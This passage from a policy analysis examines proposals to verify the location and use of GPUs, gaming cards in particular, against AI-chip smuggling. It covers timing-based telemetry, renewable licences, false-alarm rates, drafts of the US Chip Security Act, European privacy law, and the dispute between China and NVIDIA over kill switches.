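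Even a perfect count of a gaming card's operations would be hard for a regulator to use. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An RTX 5090 running at its peak 16-bit speed would need about 1,500 years to perform that many, so no single card would approach the threshold. To find a group of cards that had trained a model together, a regulator would have to collect counts from a very large number of owners and work out which cards belonged to the group.

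Another approach is to recognise AI work from its effects, such as power use and network traffic. In tests covering ten kinds of model, classifiers identified AI training from such data with 95% accuracy. The tests relied on cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against users who disguise what they are doing.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested a method that doesn't rely on the GPU's own counters or on the computer around it. A remote server sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. If the GPU is busy, the answer should come late. They built four versions:

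- **Hash search.** The GPU tries many inputs to a scrambling function until one gives an output below a target. Every attempt also takes up some memory.
- **Repeated squaring.** The GPU squares a very large number again and again. Each step needs the previous result, so adding processors doesn't speed it up.
- **Matrix multiplication.** The GPU multiplies matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, which occupies the tensor cores.
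- **Memory check.** The GPU keeps a large block of random data in its own memory and must use it to answer challenges that arrive at unpredictable times. If another program has pushed the data out into the computer's main memory, the GPU takes longer to read it.

Monfared and colleagues ran the hash and squaring puzzles on an NVIDIA T4, an older data-centre GPU, and the other two on an H100. They then ran language models on the same GPUs. On the T4, a model occupying about 9 GB of memory delayed the hash search more than one occupying 2 GB. Squaring times varied less than hash search times, which depend heavily on luck. On the H100, larger models delayed the matrix puzzle more.

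The memory check gave the clearest signal. In 550 measurements with a 60 GB block, answers took over 350 ms longer when the block was in the computer's main memory than when it was in the GPU's. A model with 72 billion weights, too big for the H100's memory, pushed part of the block out and visibly delayed the answer.

In ten-minute trials, the three calculation puzzles used extra power throughout, and the hash and squaring puzzles noticeably slowed the language models. The memory check had almost no effect on power use or speed, but it has to take up a large part of the GPU's memory to work. Monfared and colleagues showed that a busy GPU responds differently from an idle one, but they didn't set thresholds or measure false-alarm rates, so their experiments don't show how often the method would lead to a false accusation.

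An extra 20 ms of delay on a home connection wouldn't hide a gap of 350 ms, so ordinary broadband should disrupt the memory check much less than it disrupts a location check. The bigger problem is that the check needs 60 GB, three-quarters of the memory of a standard H100. The same share of an RTX 5090 would be 24 GB, leaving 8 GB for the game. A late answer also shows only that the card is busy, as a gaming card often is.

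These puzzles need no special circuits, so cards already sold could take part if their owners installed the software. But without a secret key, the server can't verify which card answered. Monfared and colleagues describe a numerical fingerprint that can distinguish one GPU model from another, though not two cards of the same model.

### Licences that a card must renew

A renewable licence makes a card's normal performance depend on continued permission. An authority signs a certificate that is valid for a set time or number of operations. The chip checks the signature and slows down or stops when the allowance runs out. In one scheme Ansari describes, an unlicensed GPU runs at 1% of its normal performance.

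Another design, by James Petrie, spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each controlling some essential function. At 40,000 transistors each, they would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once engineers add protection against physical attacks. Intel On Demand applies a related idea commercially by letting customers pay to activate processor features, but Ansari rates licence-based off switches for AI chips as requiring research and development. Remote disablement is also politically speculative, because few countries would want another government to have that power.

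Foster nevertheless plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to verify their licences before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The bill is meant to go further than a location check, which can show that a chip is in the wrong country but can't stop it from working.

It would be difficult to choose how long a gaming card's licence should last. With a 30-day licence, a diverted card keeps working for 15 days on average after it leaves the country, assuming that it leaves at a random point in the cycle and nobody renews the licence. But a gamer who returns to a PC after two months has to renew the licence before playing. A one-year licence is more convenient, but lets a diverted card work for six months on average, longer than the 100 days assumed above for a large training run. If 150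 million cards renewed every month and one renewal in 1,000 wrongly failed, 150,000 people a month would have a crippled card.

NVIDIA could add a licence check to the driver for older cards, but NiceHash completely defeated the mining limit in about 14 months. A check in the chip should last longer, but buyers would have to trust whoever made it. For security hardware under an international agreement, Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one in 1,000 finished devices in depth. An attacker who slipped in 1,000 compromised devices would then have a 63% chance of being caught. At the current rate of sales, examining one in 1,000 new desktop gaming cards would mean about 47,000 examinations a year.

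### What changes in a home

A data-centre GPU usually stays in one rack and runs day and night, and its owner has staff who can answer a regulator's questions. Gaming cards spend long periods switched off. A card that misses a check is far more likely to be in a drawer, in an offline PC, or in a PC whose owner is on holiday than in a smuggler's warehouse.

Cards also move for innocent reasons, such as when a student takes a PC to a university abroad or a family emigrates. If an owner sells a card without reporting the sale, the letter about its current location goes to the seller. Someone who gets an unexpected email demanding proof of a graphics card's location may also reasonably delete it as a scam.

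Even a very accurate system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 150 million cards are in use and 30,000 of them are in a prohibited country. The system detects 95% of the misplaced cards, or 28,500. It wrongly flags 0.1% of the remaining 149,970,000, or about 150,000. The share of flagged cards that are truly misplaced is

$$\frac{28{,}500}{28{,}500 + 149{,}970} \approx 16\%$$

About five of every six investigations would therefore involve an innocent owner. At one hour per case, a single round of checks would occupy about 100 full-time investigators for a year.

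A card that fails the check because of a slow connection, or because privacy software routes its traffic through another country, will probably fail a second check for the same reason. If the errors were independent, retesting the flagged cards would leave only about 150 false alarms and 27,000 correct ones.

How the system treats cards that don't respond matters even more. If 5% of honest owners are offline during a round of checks and the system flags all their cards, that adds 7.5 million false alarms, and fewer than one flagged card in 200 is actually in the wrong place. If the system ignores unresponsive cards, smugglers can avoid detection by keeping theirs offline. Allowing more time to respond reduces false alarms but also gives smugglers more time.

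Tracking fewer cards makes flags considerably more reliable. If the authorities tracked only 5 million high-end cards, and all 30,000 misplaced cards were among them, 85% of flagged cards would be misplaced, given the same error rates. If 300,000 out of 10 million data-centre GPUs were misplaced, the figure would be 97% (all these totals are illustrative). A government that wanted to track gaming cards would therefore have a strong practical reason, as well as a privacy reason, to exempt the RTX 5070 and everything below it.

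### Designs that reveal less

An independent organisation could run the landmark servers, measure the delays and report only a signed yes or no on whether a card is in a permitted country. The manufacturer and the government would not receive the distance, the internet address or the time of the check. CSET recommends that a third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest, but this arrangement could also keep this data private.

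The organisation would still see the internet address and the time of each reply, so owners would have to trust it to delete them. Location would also be harder to verify near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, and a landmark there could rule out China only if the reply took under 1.5 ms, so a home connection with 20 ms of delay would never pass. Relying on the internet address instead would make the result much easier to fake.

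A tracking system could also hide each card's identity. Ansari mentions anonymised pings among the privacy features that Petrie and others have proposed for AI chips. With suitable cryptography, a card can prove that it is a genuine NVIDIA RTX 5090 without revealing which one. But if a card failed the check anonymously, investigators couldn't tell which card it was. The system could reveal a card's identity only when it fails, which would protect most owners, but not the 150,000 in the example whose cards fail by mistake. Anonymity also makes it harder to notice when someone has extracted the key from one card and is using it to answer for many others.

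Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a method in which neighbouring machines regularly confirm that they are still together, without needing to know where they are. Anyone who wants to move one machine unnoticed has to move the whole group. That may suit a data centre with thousands of GPUs, but a gaming PC usually has no such neighbours.

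Sellers could also limit location checks to bulk buyers. NVIDIA's new rule for foreign cloud companies works through its business relationship with them, and a distributor could similarly require checks for any order of, say, 1,000 RTX 5090s. Ordinary gamers would not have to send any location data. But NVIDIA would first have to offer attestation on gaming cards, and buyers could avoid the checks by buying cards one at a time.

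## Privacy and sovereignty in laws and public statements

The US Congress is close to requiring some check against diversion on exports of advanced AI chips. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, covered the strongest gaming cards as well as data-centre GPUs. By June 2026 its House sponsor had removed gaming cards, so the Act will probably not put telemetry in people's homes. But its drafts show what lawmakers were prepared to ask of a card's owner, and China cited American tracking plans when it questioned NVIDIA's chips.

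### From one required check to a choice of four

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led it in the House. According to Transformer, the bill gained support in July 2025, when the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

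Sponsors of smaller bills often try to attach them to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, because Congress has passed one every year for decades. In 2026, the Senate's version included the Act, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026), which also reported that the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but not endorsed it. The House passed a version with no comparable chip provisions, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Pressure to keep the Act in the bill grew in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) connects this with reports that US officials suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation, of being a Chinese intelligence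 asset. China's foreign ministry called the allegations unfounded.

On 4 December 2026 Eastland reported for Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill with minimal changes. Congress had not yet released or voted on the final text, so the earlier drafts are the best guide to what the Act would require.

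Those drafts differ a good deal. The table compares the original bill (reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025), a revision from two months later (the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, 2025), and the text Huizenga proposed for the defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
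| Chips covered | Everything under the export list's AI-chip entries | The same, but the Commerce Department may narrow it to chips marketed for AI data centres | Only chips and products designed or marketed for data centres |
| Accepted checks | Location verification | Audits, certifications, pings or another location check | Audits, attestations, pings or another check against diversion |
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
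| Remote disabling | Commerce must study ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | Commerce need not require a kill switch | Commerce need not require a kill switch |

The June amendment gives Commerce four kinds of check to choose from:

- **Audits.** Somebody regularly visits the approved site and counts the chips.
- **Attestations.** An American company, its subsidiary or another firm that Commerce trusts regularly confirms that it can account for every chip. An American company must also show that it controls the chips' operation, repair and disposal.
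- **Pings.** The chip answers a trusted landmark server, which limits how far away it can be.
- **Anything else** that gives Commerce "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

Of these, only pings necessarily require data from the chip. Commerce may also vary the requirements by region and company. An American cloud company in Frankfurt might only have to sign a statement, while a little-known firm in Malaysia might have to accept pings.

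If the president signs this version at the end of December 2026, Commerce must tell Congress by late July 2027 which checks it plans to use. It must propose regulations by late September and finish them by the end of 2027. It then has until the end of 2028 to assess stronger checks and may take two more years to require them.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticizes this four-year wait and notes similar deadlines in the version the committee passed. Rehman has no legal training but makes a good practical point about the audits, which the text requires only to be "periodic". A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive.

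### Why gaming cards drop out

The May 2025 bill defined a covered product only by its place on the export list. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 score above 4,800 and come under entry 3A090, so the bill covered them but not weaker cards such as the RTX 5070. If RTX 5090s make up 2% of new boards, as guessed above, the bill would have applied to about 940,000 cards a year, minus those sold in the United States.

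The bill also let Commerce keep a record of "the location and current end-user of each such product" abroad. It did not limit these records to companies, so a gamer in Madrid who bought an RTX 5090 could have been listed as its current end user. On a literal reading, a student who took a gaming PC from Boston to Madrid could have been listed too, because carrying a card abroad is an export.

The June 2026 amendment keeps the list entries and adds encryption-related ones, but it excludes products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". A gaming card above the threshold still needs an export licence or an exception, but not a security mechanism. NVIDIA also puts the RTX 5090's chip in professional products, but this should not affect the gaming card's exclusion, because the exclusion applies separately to finished products that contain a covered chip.

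The amendment is worded slightly carelessly, since it defines a "covered integrated circuit product" but attaches the exclusion to a "covered integrated circuit". The intention is still clear enough. Under a separate clause, Commerce has no duty to require mechanisms for exports that are not designed or marketed for AI data-centre use. Drafts from before and after the committee's vote both include such a limit, so it would be surprising if the final text dropped it.

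No draft of the Act covers cards sold and used within the United States. The May 2025 bill applied only to exports and transfers abroad, and the June amendment adds that nothing in it directs Commerce to regulate chips in the United States. Someone who bought an RTX 5090 in Los Angeles and smuggled it to Shenzhen would still break export law, but the Act would not help anyone find the card.

Professional cards are harder to classify. NVIDIA sells the RTX Pro 5500, which uses the same chip as the RTX 5090, for workstations. Whether it counts as a data-centre product would depend on how NVIDIA markets it, and the Act carries over the existing uncertainty about what "marketed" means.

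The exclusion is also weaker than a ban on tracking gaming cards. It only limits what this Act directs Commerce to do, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. BIS could presumably still make a location check a condition of an export licence for RTX 5090s. Politicians sometimes describe the Act more broadly than its text allows. According to Eastland, Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", which taken literally would include the chip in every gaming card.

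### What an identifier and a network address reveal

If a law required an RTX 5090 to answer a landmark server once a day, each reply would give the server the card's permanent identifier, the internet address it came from and the time. A single reply would not include the owner's name and would reveal little beyond a rough location and an internet provider.

A year of replies reveals much more. For example, a student's card replies from a family's broadband connection in Lyon until September, then from a university network in Dublin, apart from two weeks back in Lyon at Christmas. In March the student sells the card, and it starts replying from a flat in Cork. The server's operator now knows roughly where the student lives, studies and spends the holidays, on which days the PC was on, and that the student has dealt with somebody in Cork.

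The permanent identifier makes this possible. Home internet addresses often change, so a list of addresses alone would be hard to connect to one person, but the identifier links them all. Software that hides the address would conceal where the card is, though the operator could still recognize the card.

Several parties could link the record to a named person. The internet provider knows which customer was using an address at a given time. An online shop knows who bought the card, and NVIDIA would know which secret key belongs to which serial number. The operator of the servers may know none of this, but an authority that can demand records from all these parties could combine the data. With 150 million cards answering daily, the operator would collect about 55 billion replies a year.

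The Act's privacy provisions are limited for a system of that size. The May 2025 bill directed Commerce to "prioritize confidentiality" only when requiring additional mechanisms later. The June amendment adds cybersecurity to that duty and requires Commerce to consult privacy experts, among others. It sets no deadline for Commerce to delete records of a chip's location and user, and does not limit their use to finding diverted chips. These omissions matter more when the user is an individual than when it is a cloud company.

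There is already some evidence that uses of the data would widen. The original bill would have required Commerce to study "workload verification methods", which would extend a location check into monitoring what the chip computes. The June amendment leaves out that study. Rehman wants Commerce's records to be compulsory, partly because they could help verify a future AI treaty.

If gaming cards were tracked, the first new use for the records would probably be a popular one, such as helping the police return stolen cards. Tax officials might then want to find people who rent out their cards' computing power, and divorce lawyers might want to know where a spouse's PC had been. This is speculation, but each request would be easier to make once the records existed.

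### How European law would probably treat a home check

No European court or data-protection authority seems to have ruled on location checks for graphics cards, so applying the general rules to them involves a good deal of inference.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable person, and its definition mentions identification numbers, location data and online identifiers. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that even a dynamic IP address can be personal data for a website operator that has legal means of getting the visitor identified. A message containing a card's permanent identifier and its owner's home IP address would therefore almost certainly be personal data. The same message from a card in a company's server rack would usually identify only the company, and so would usually fall outside the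 GDPR, which protects only people.

Under the GDPR, whoever collected replies from homes would need a legal basis. An obligation under an American statute would not qualify, because the GDPR accepts only legal obligations under the law of the EU or a member state. Consent must be freely given, and it hardly would be if refusing made a $5,000 card stop working. NVIDIA could argue that it has a legitimate interest in preventing smuggling, but it would have to weigh this against the interests of owners, nearly all of whom are innocent, and owners could object. The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data to foreign authorities, which would complicate sharing the data with the US government.

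A separate rule, in the EU's ePrivacy Directive, may be the bigger obstacle. It led to Europe's cookie banners, but it applies to any information stored on a user's device, personal or not. Storing or reading that information requires the user's consent, unless it is necessary to transmit a message or to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested. European data-protection authorities interpret the rule broadly. A server that makes a graphics card sign a challenge and return the result is probably gaining access to information on the device. The exception for requested services would not apply, because gamers have not requested an export-control check.

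If that reading is right, the owner of a gaming card must be able to refuse the check, and to withdraw consent later as easily as they gave it. In other words, European law would probably require the off switch that makes tracking useless against smugglers. (The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in November 2025, so some of the details may change.)

European governments could get round this by passing their own laws. The directive lets member states restrict these rights for national security or to fight crime, if the measure is necessary and proportionate. But in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court of Justice ruled that governments could not make telephone and internet companies keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. Logging the location of every gaming card in Europe to find a few thousand smuggled ones looks similar. A check that covered only RTX 5090s,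 returned a yes or no and stored no addresses would be more likely to survive a legal challenge.

The June amendment requires Commerce to propose how its rules would work in countries whose laws protect data privacy or require data to stay within the country, and allows flexibility where those laws require it. For a European data centre, Commerce could accept audits. Inspecting a cloud company's racks raises few privacy problems, but inspecting gaming cards would mean visiting people's homes.

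### Tracking quantities instead of people

In a 2024 paper, Sastry and colleagues proposed tracking only the chips, or the quantities of chips, for which tracking has little effect on individuals' privacy.

Congress has taken only the first half of that idea. The Act separates products by how their makers design and market them, which usually works as a substitute for privacy but sometimes fails badly. Ten thousand RTX 5090s in a single hall in Malaysia would be exempt, although checking on them would intrude on nobody's private life. Meanwhile, a hobbyist in Berlin who buys a used A100, a data-centre GPU just above the threshold, could come under the Act even if the chip is in a bedroom. (American export law also covers some transfers from one foreign user to another.)

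A rule requiring buyers of more than, say, 100 RTX 5090s to accept audits would cover the hall in Malaysia and exempt the hobbyist. But like other checks on bulk buyers, it would miss a stockpile built from small purchases. To detect such a stockpile after the sale without a tip-off, the authorities would need data from everyone's cards, which the threshold was meant to avoid.

### China's questions about the H20

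On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in the H20, its data-centre GPU for China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It told the company to submit an explanation and supporting documents.

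The regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device. Its worry about future chips was better founded. The bill then before Congress would have told Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and a Chinese official could reasonably read that as a plan for remote disabling. The House Rules Committee's draft, dated 15 July, had already added the clause that said Commerce need not require a kill switch, but Beijing may not have seen it.

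NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a longer statement by its chief security officer, David Reber, that uses the Clipper chip as a warning. Reber argued that a kill switch or built-in backdoor would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit. He argued that companies should fix vulnerabilities and that governments should not order them to create new ones.

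Reber did not object to all telemetry. When some people compared kill switches to the phone functions that find or erase a lost device, he answered that those functions are optional software under the user's control. By that standard, a location tool that the owner can switch off is acceptable. His defense does not quite extend to a compulsory check, even one that can't disable the chip. NVIDIA has moved somewhat away from his position by making Fleet Intelligence a condition for foreign cloud companies.

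Both sides had interests that could explain their statements. NVIDIA would lose customers worldwide if anyone found a backdoor, so it had good reason to avoid building one and to deny it if it had. Outsiders can't check by inspection because much of the firmware is secret. China's preference for domestic chips gave it a motive to cast doubt on NVIDIA's. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation card NVIDIA made for China, and customs reportedly blocked the RTX 5090 D V2 the following May. Industrial policy would explain both China's statements and these restrictions even if Beijing believed NVIDIA's denial.

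### A location check is not a kill switch, but it may lead to one

A location check obtains information from a chip but gives nobody else control over it, and an owner who disconnects the chip from the internet can keep using it. A kill switch lets an outsider stop the chip from working, either by sending a command or by refusing to renew a permission. An innocent owner gets a letter if a location check goes wrong, but loses the use of the card if a kill switch does. An attacker who gained control of the kill switch might disable a very large number of owners' cards on the same day.

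The June amendment draws the same distinction. Under it, Commerce may accept pings as a check, but nothing in the Act directs it to require kill switches, geofences that stop a chip from working outside a permitted area, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. As with gaming cards, the amendment does not prohibit Commerce from requiring them.

Foreign buyers have some reason to think that Washington could gain the power to switch off their chips. Foster's planned bill for 2027 would already give it that power through operating licences, because a chip that can't connect without Washington's permission is unusable for most purposes in a data centre.

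A manufacturer may not need new circuits to restrict a product. NVIDIA put its mining limit partly in the driver, and Sony removed Linux from PlayStations that people had already bought. Whoever can sign a firmware update can in principle sign one that makes the hardware worse, and an owner who refuses to install it also misses the security fixes. A promise that today's software only measures distance may therefore do little to reassure buyers who don't trust the American government.

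Other industries have used remote disabling for purposes that most people would support. In 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in occupied Ukraine and moved some of it to Chechnya, where they found that somebody had locked it remotely. The case is a strong example for supporters of kill switches, but a foreign farmer might also conclude from it that somebody else can lock his tractor.

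Location checks raise a sovereignty problem even if they never lead to anything else. The Commerce Department's record would include the location and user of every covered chip abroad, and some of those users would be foreign ministries, armed forces and their contractors. A friendly government may not want the United States to have that list, or may not trust it to keep the list from China. Gaming cards would add little to this problem, because the location of a home PC hardly matters to a government's security. The fear of disabling does extend to gaming cards, since private owners have no diplomatic channel for complaints.

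### The argument over whether to require checks

Chip companies first disputed the need for the Act. Jensen Huang said in 2025 there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Transformer reported. Guilty pleas since then from Hao Global and a Super Micro contractor have made that position very hard to defend.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected that tracking might be infeasible. That objection fits the May 2025 bill better than the June amendment, which requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law and accepts audits, which don't depend on new technology. The association's members could also lose sales if foreign buyers come to distrust American chips.

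Foster's account of NVIDIA's private assurances further undermines the objection, though it is unconfirmed and he is promoting his own bill. Newsroom America quotes him describing the representatives' reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Within weeks, NVIDIA announced a new rule for foreign cloud companies, which suggests that he was right.

NVIDIA can still do far less in a data centre than the Act's supporters want. Its data-centre customers install the software and cooperate with it, while a smuggler would try to fool it. There is even less evidence that this could work for a gaming card on a home connection.

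Security specialists worry that a compulsory check could expose the chip to new attacks, since attackers can probe any program that answers messages from the internet. The June amendment acknowledges this risk but oddly schedules the first mechanisms before the analysis of it. The mechanisms are due one year after the Act becomes law, while an analysis of new vulnerabilities is explicitly required only in the study of enhanced mechanisms, due after two years. Until then, the amendment includes only a general instruction to consult cybersecurity experts and follow good practice. Doing the vulnerability analysis first would have little downside, particularly if Commerce relied on audits in the meantime.

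Supporters of the Chip Security Act mostly argue that doing nothing is dangerous. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast said that anyone exporting advanced chips needs confidence that the chips won't reach the Chinese military. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged members of Congress to vote for the bill as a bipartisan national-security measure against smuggling. These arguments concern chips that can equip a military data centre, and they are much weaker when applied to a single gaming card.

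In return, every version of the bill would have Commerce consider recommending looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms, which might let exporters sell more of them to countries that Washington now distrusts. A cloud company in the Gulf might gladly accept pings in exchange for 10,000 GPUs. Gamers would get nothing comparable, because in most countries they can already buy the card.

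Some advocates of location verification for AI chips would profit from a law requiring it. Lucid Computing, for example, is a start-up that sells the technology and would gain customers. Such companies may still be right about what their products can do, and may know more about it than anyone in Congress. But their demonstrations would be more convincing if an independent laboratory repeated them while someone actively tried to cheat.
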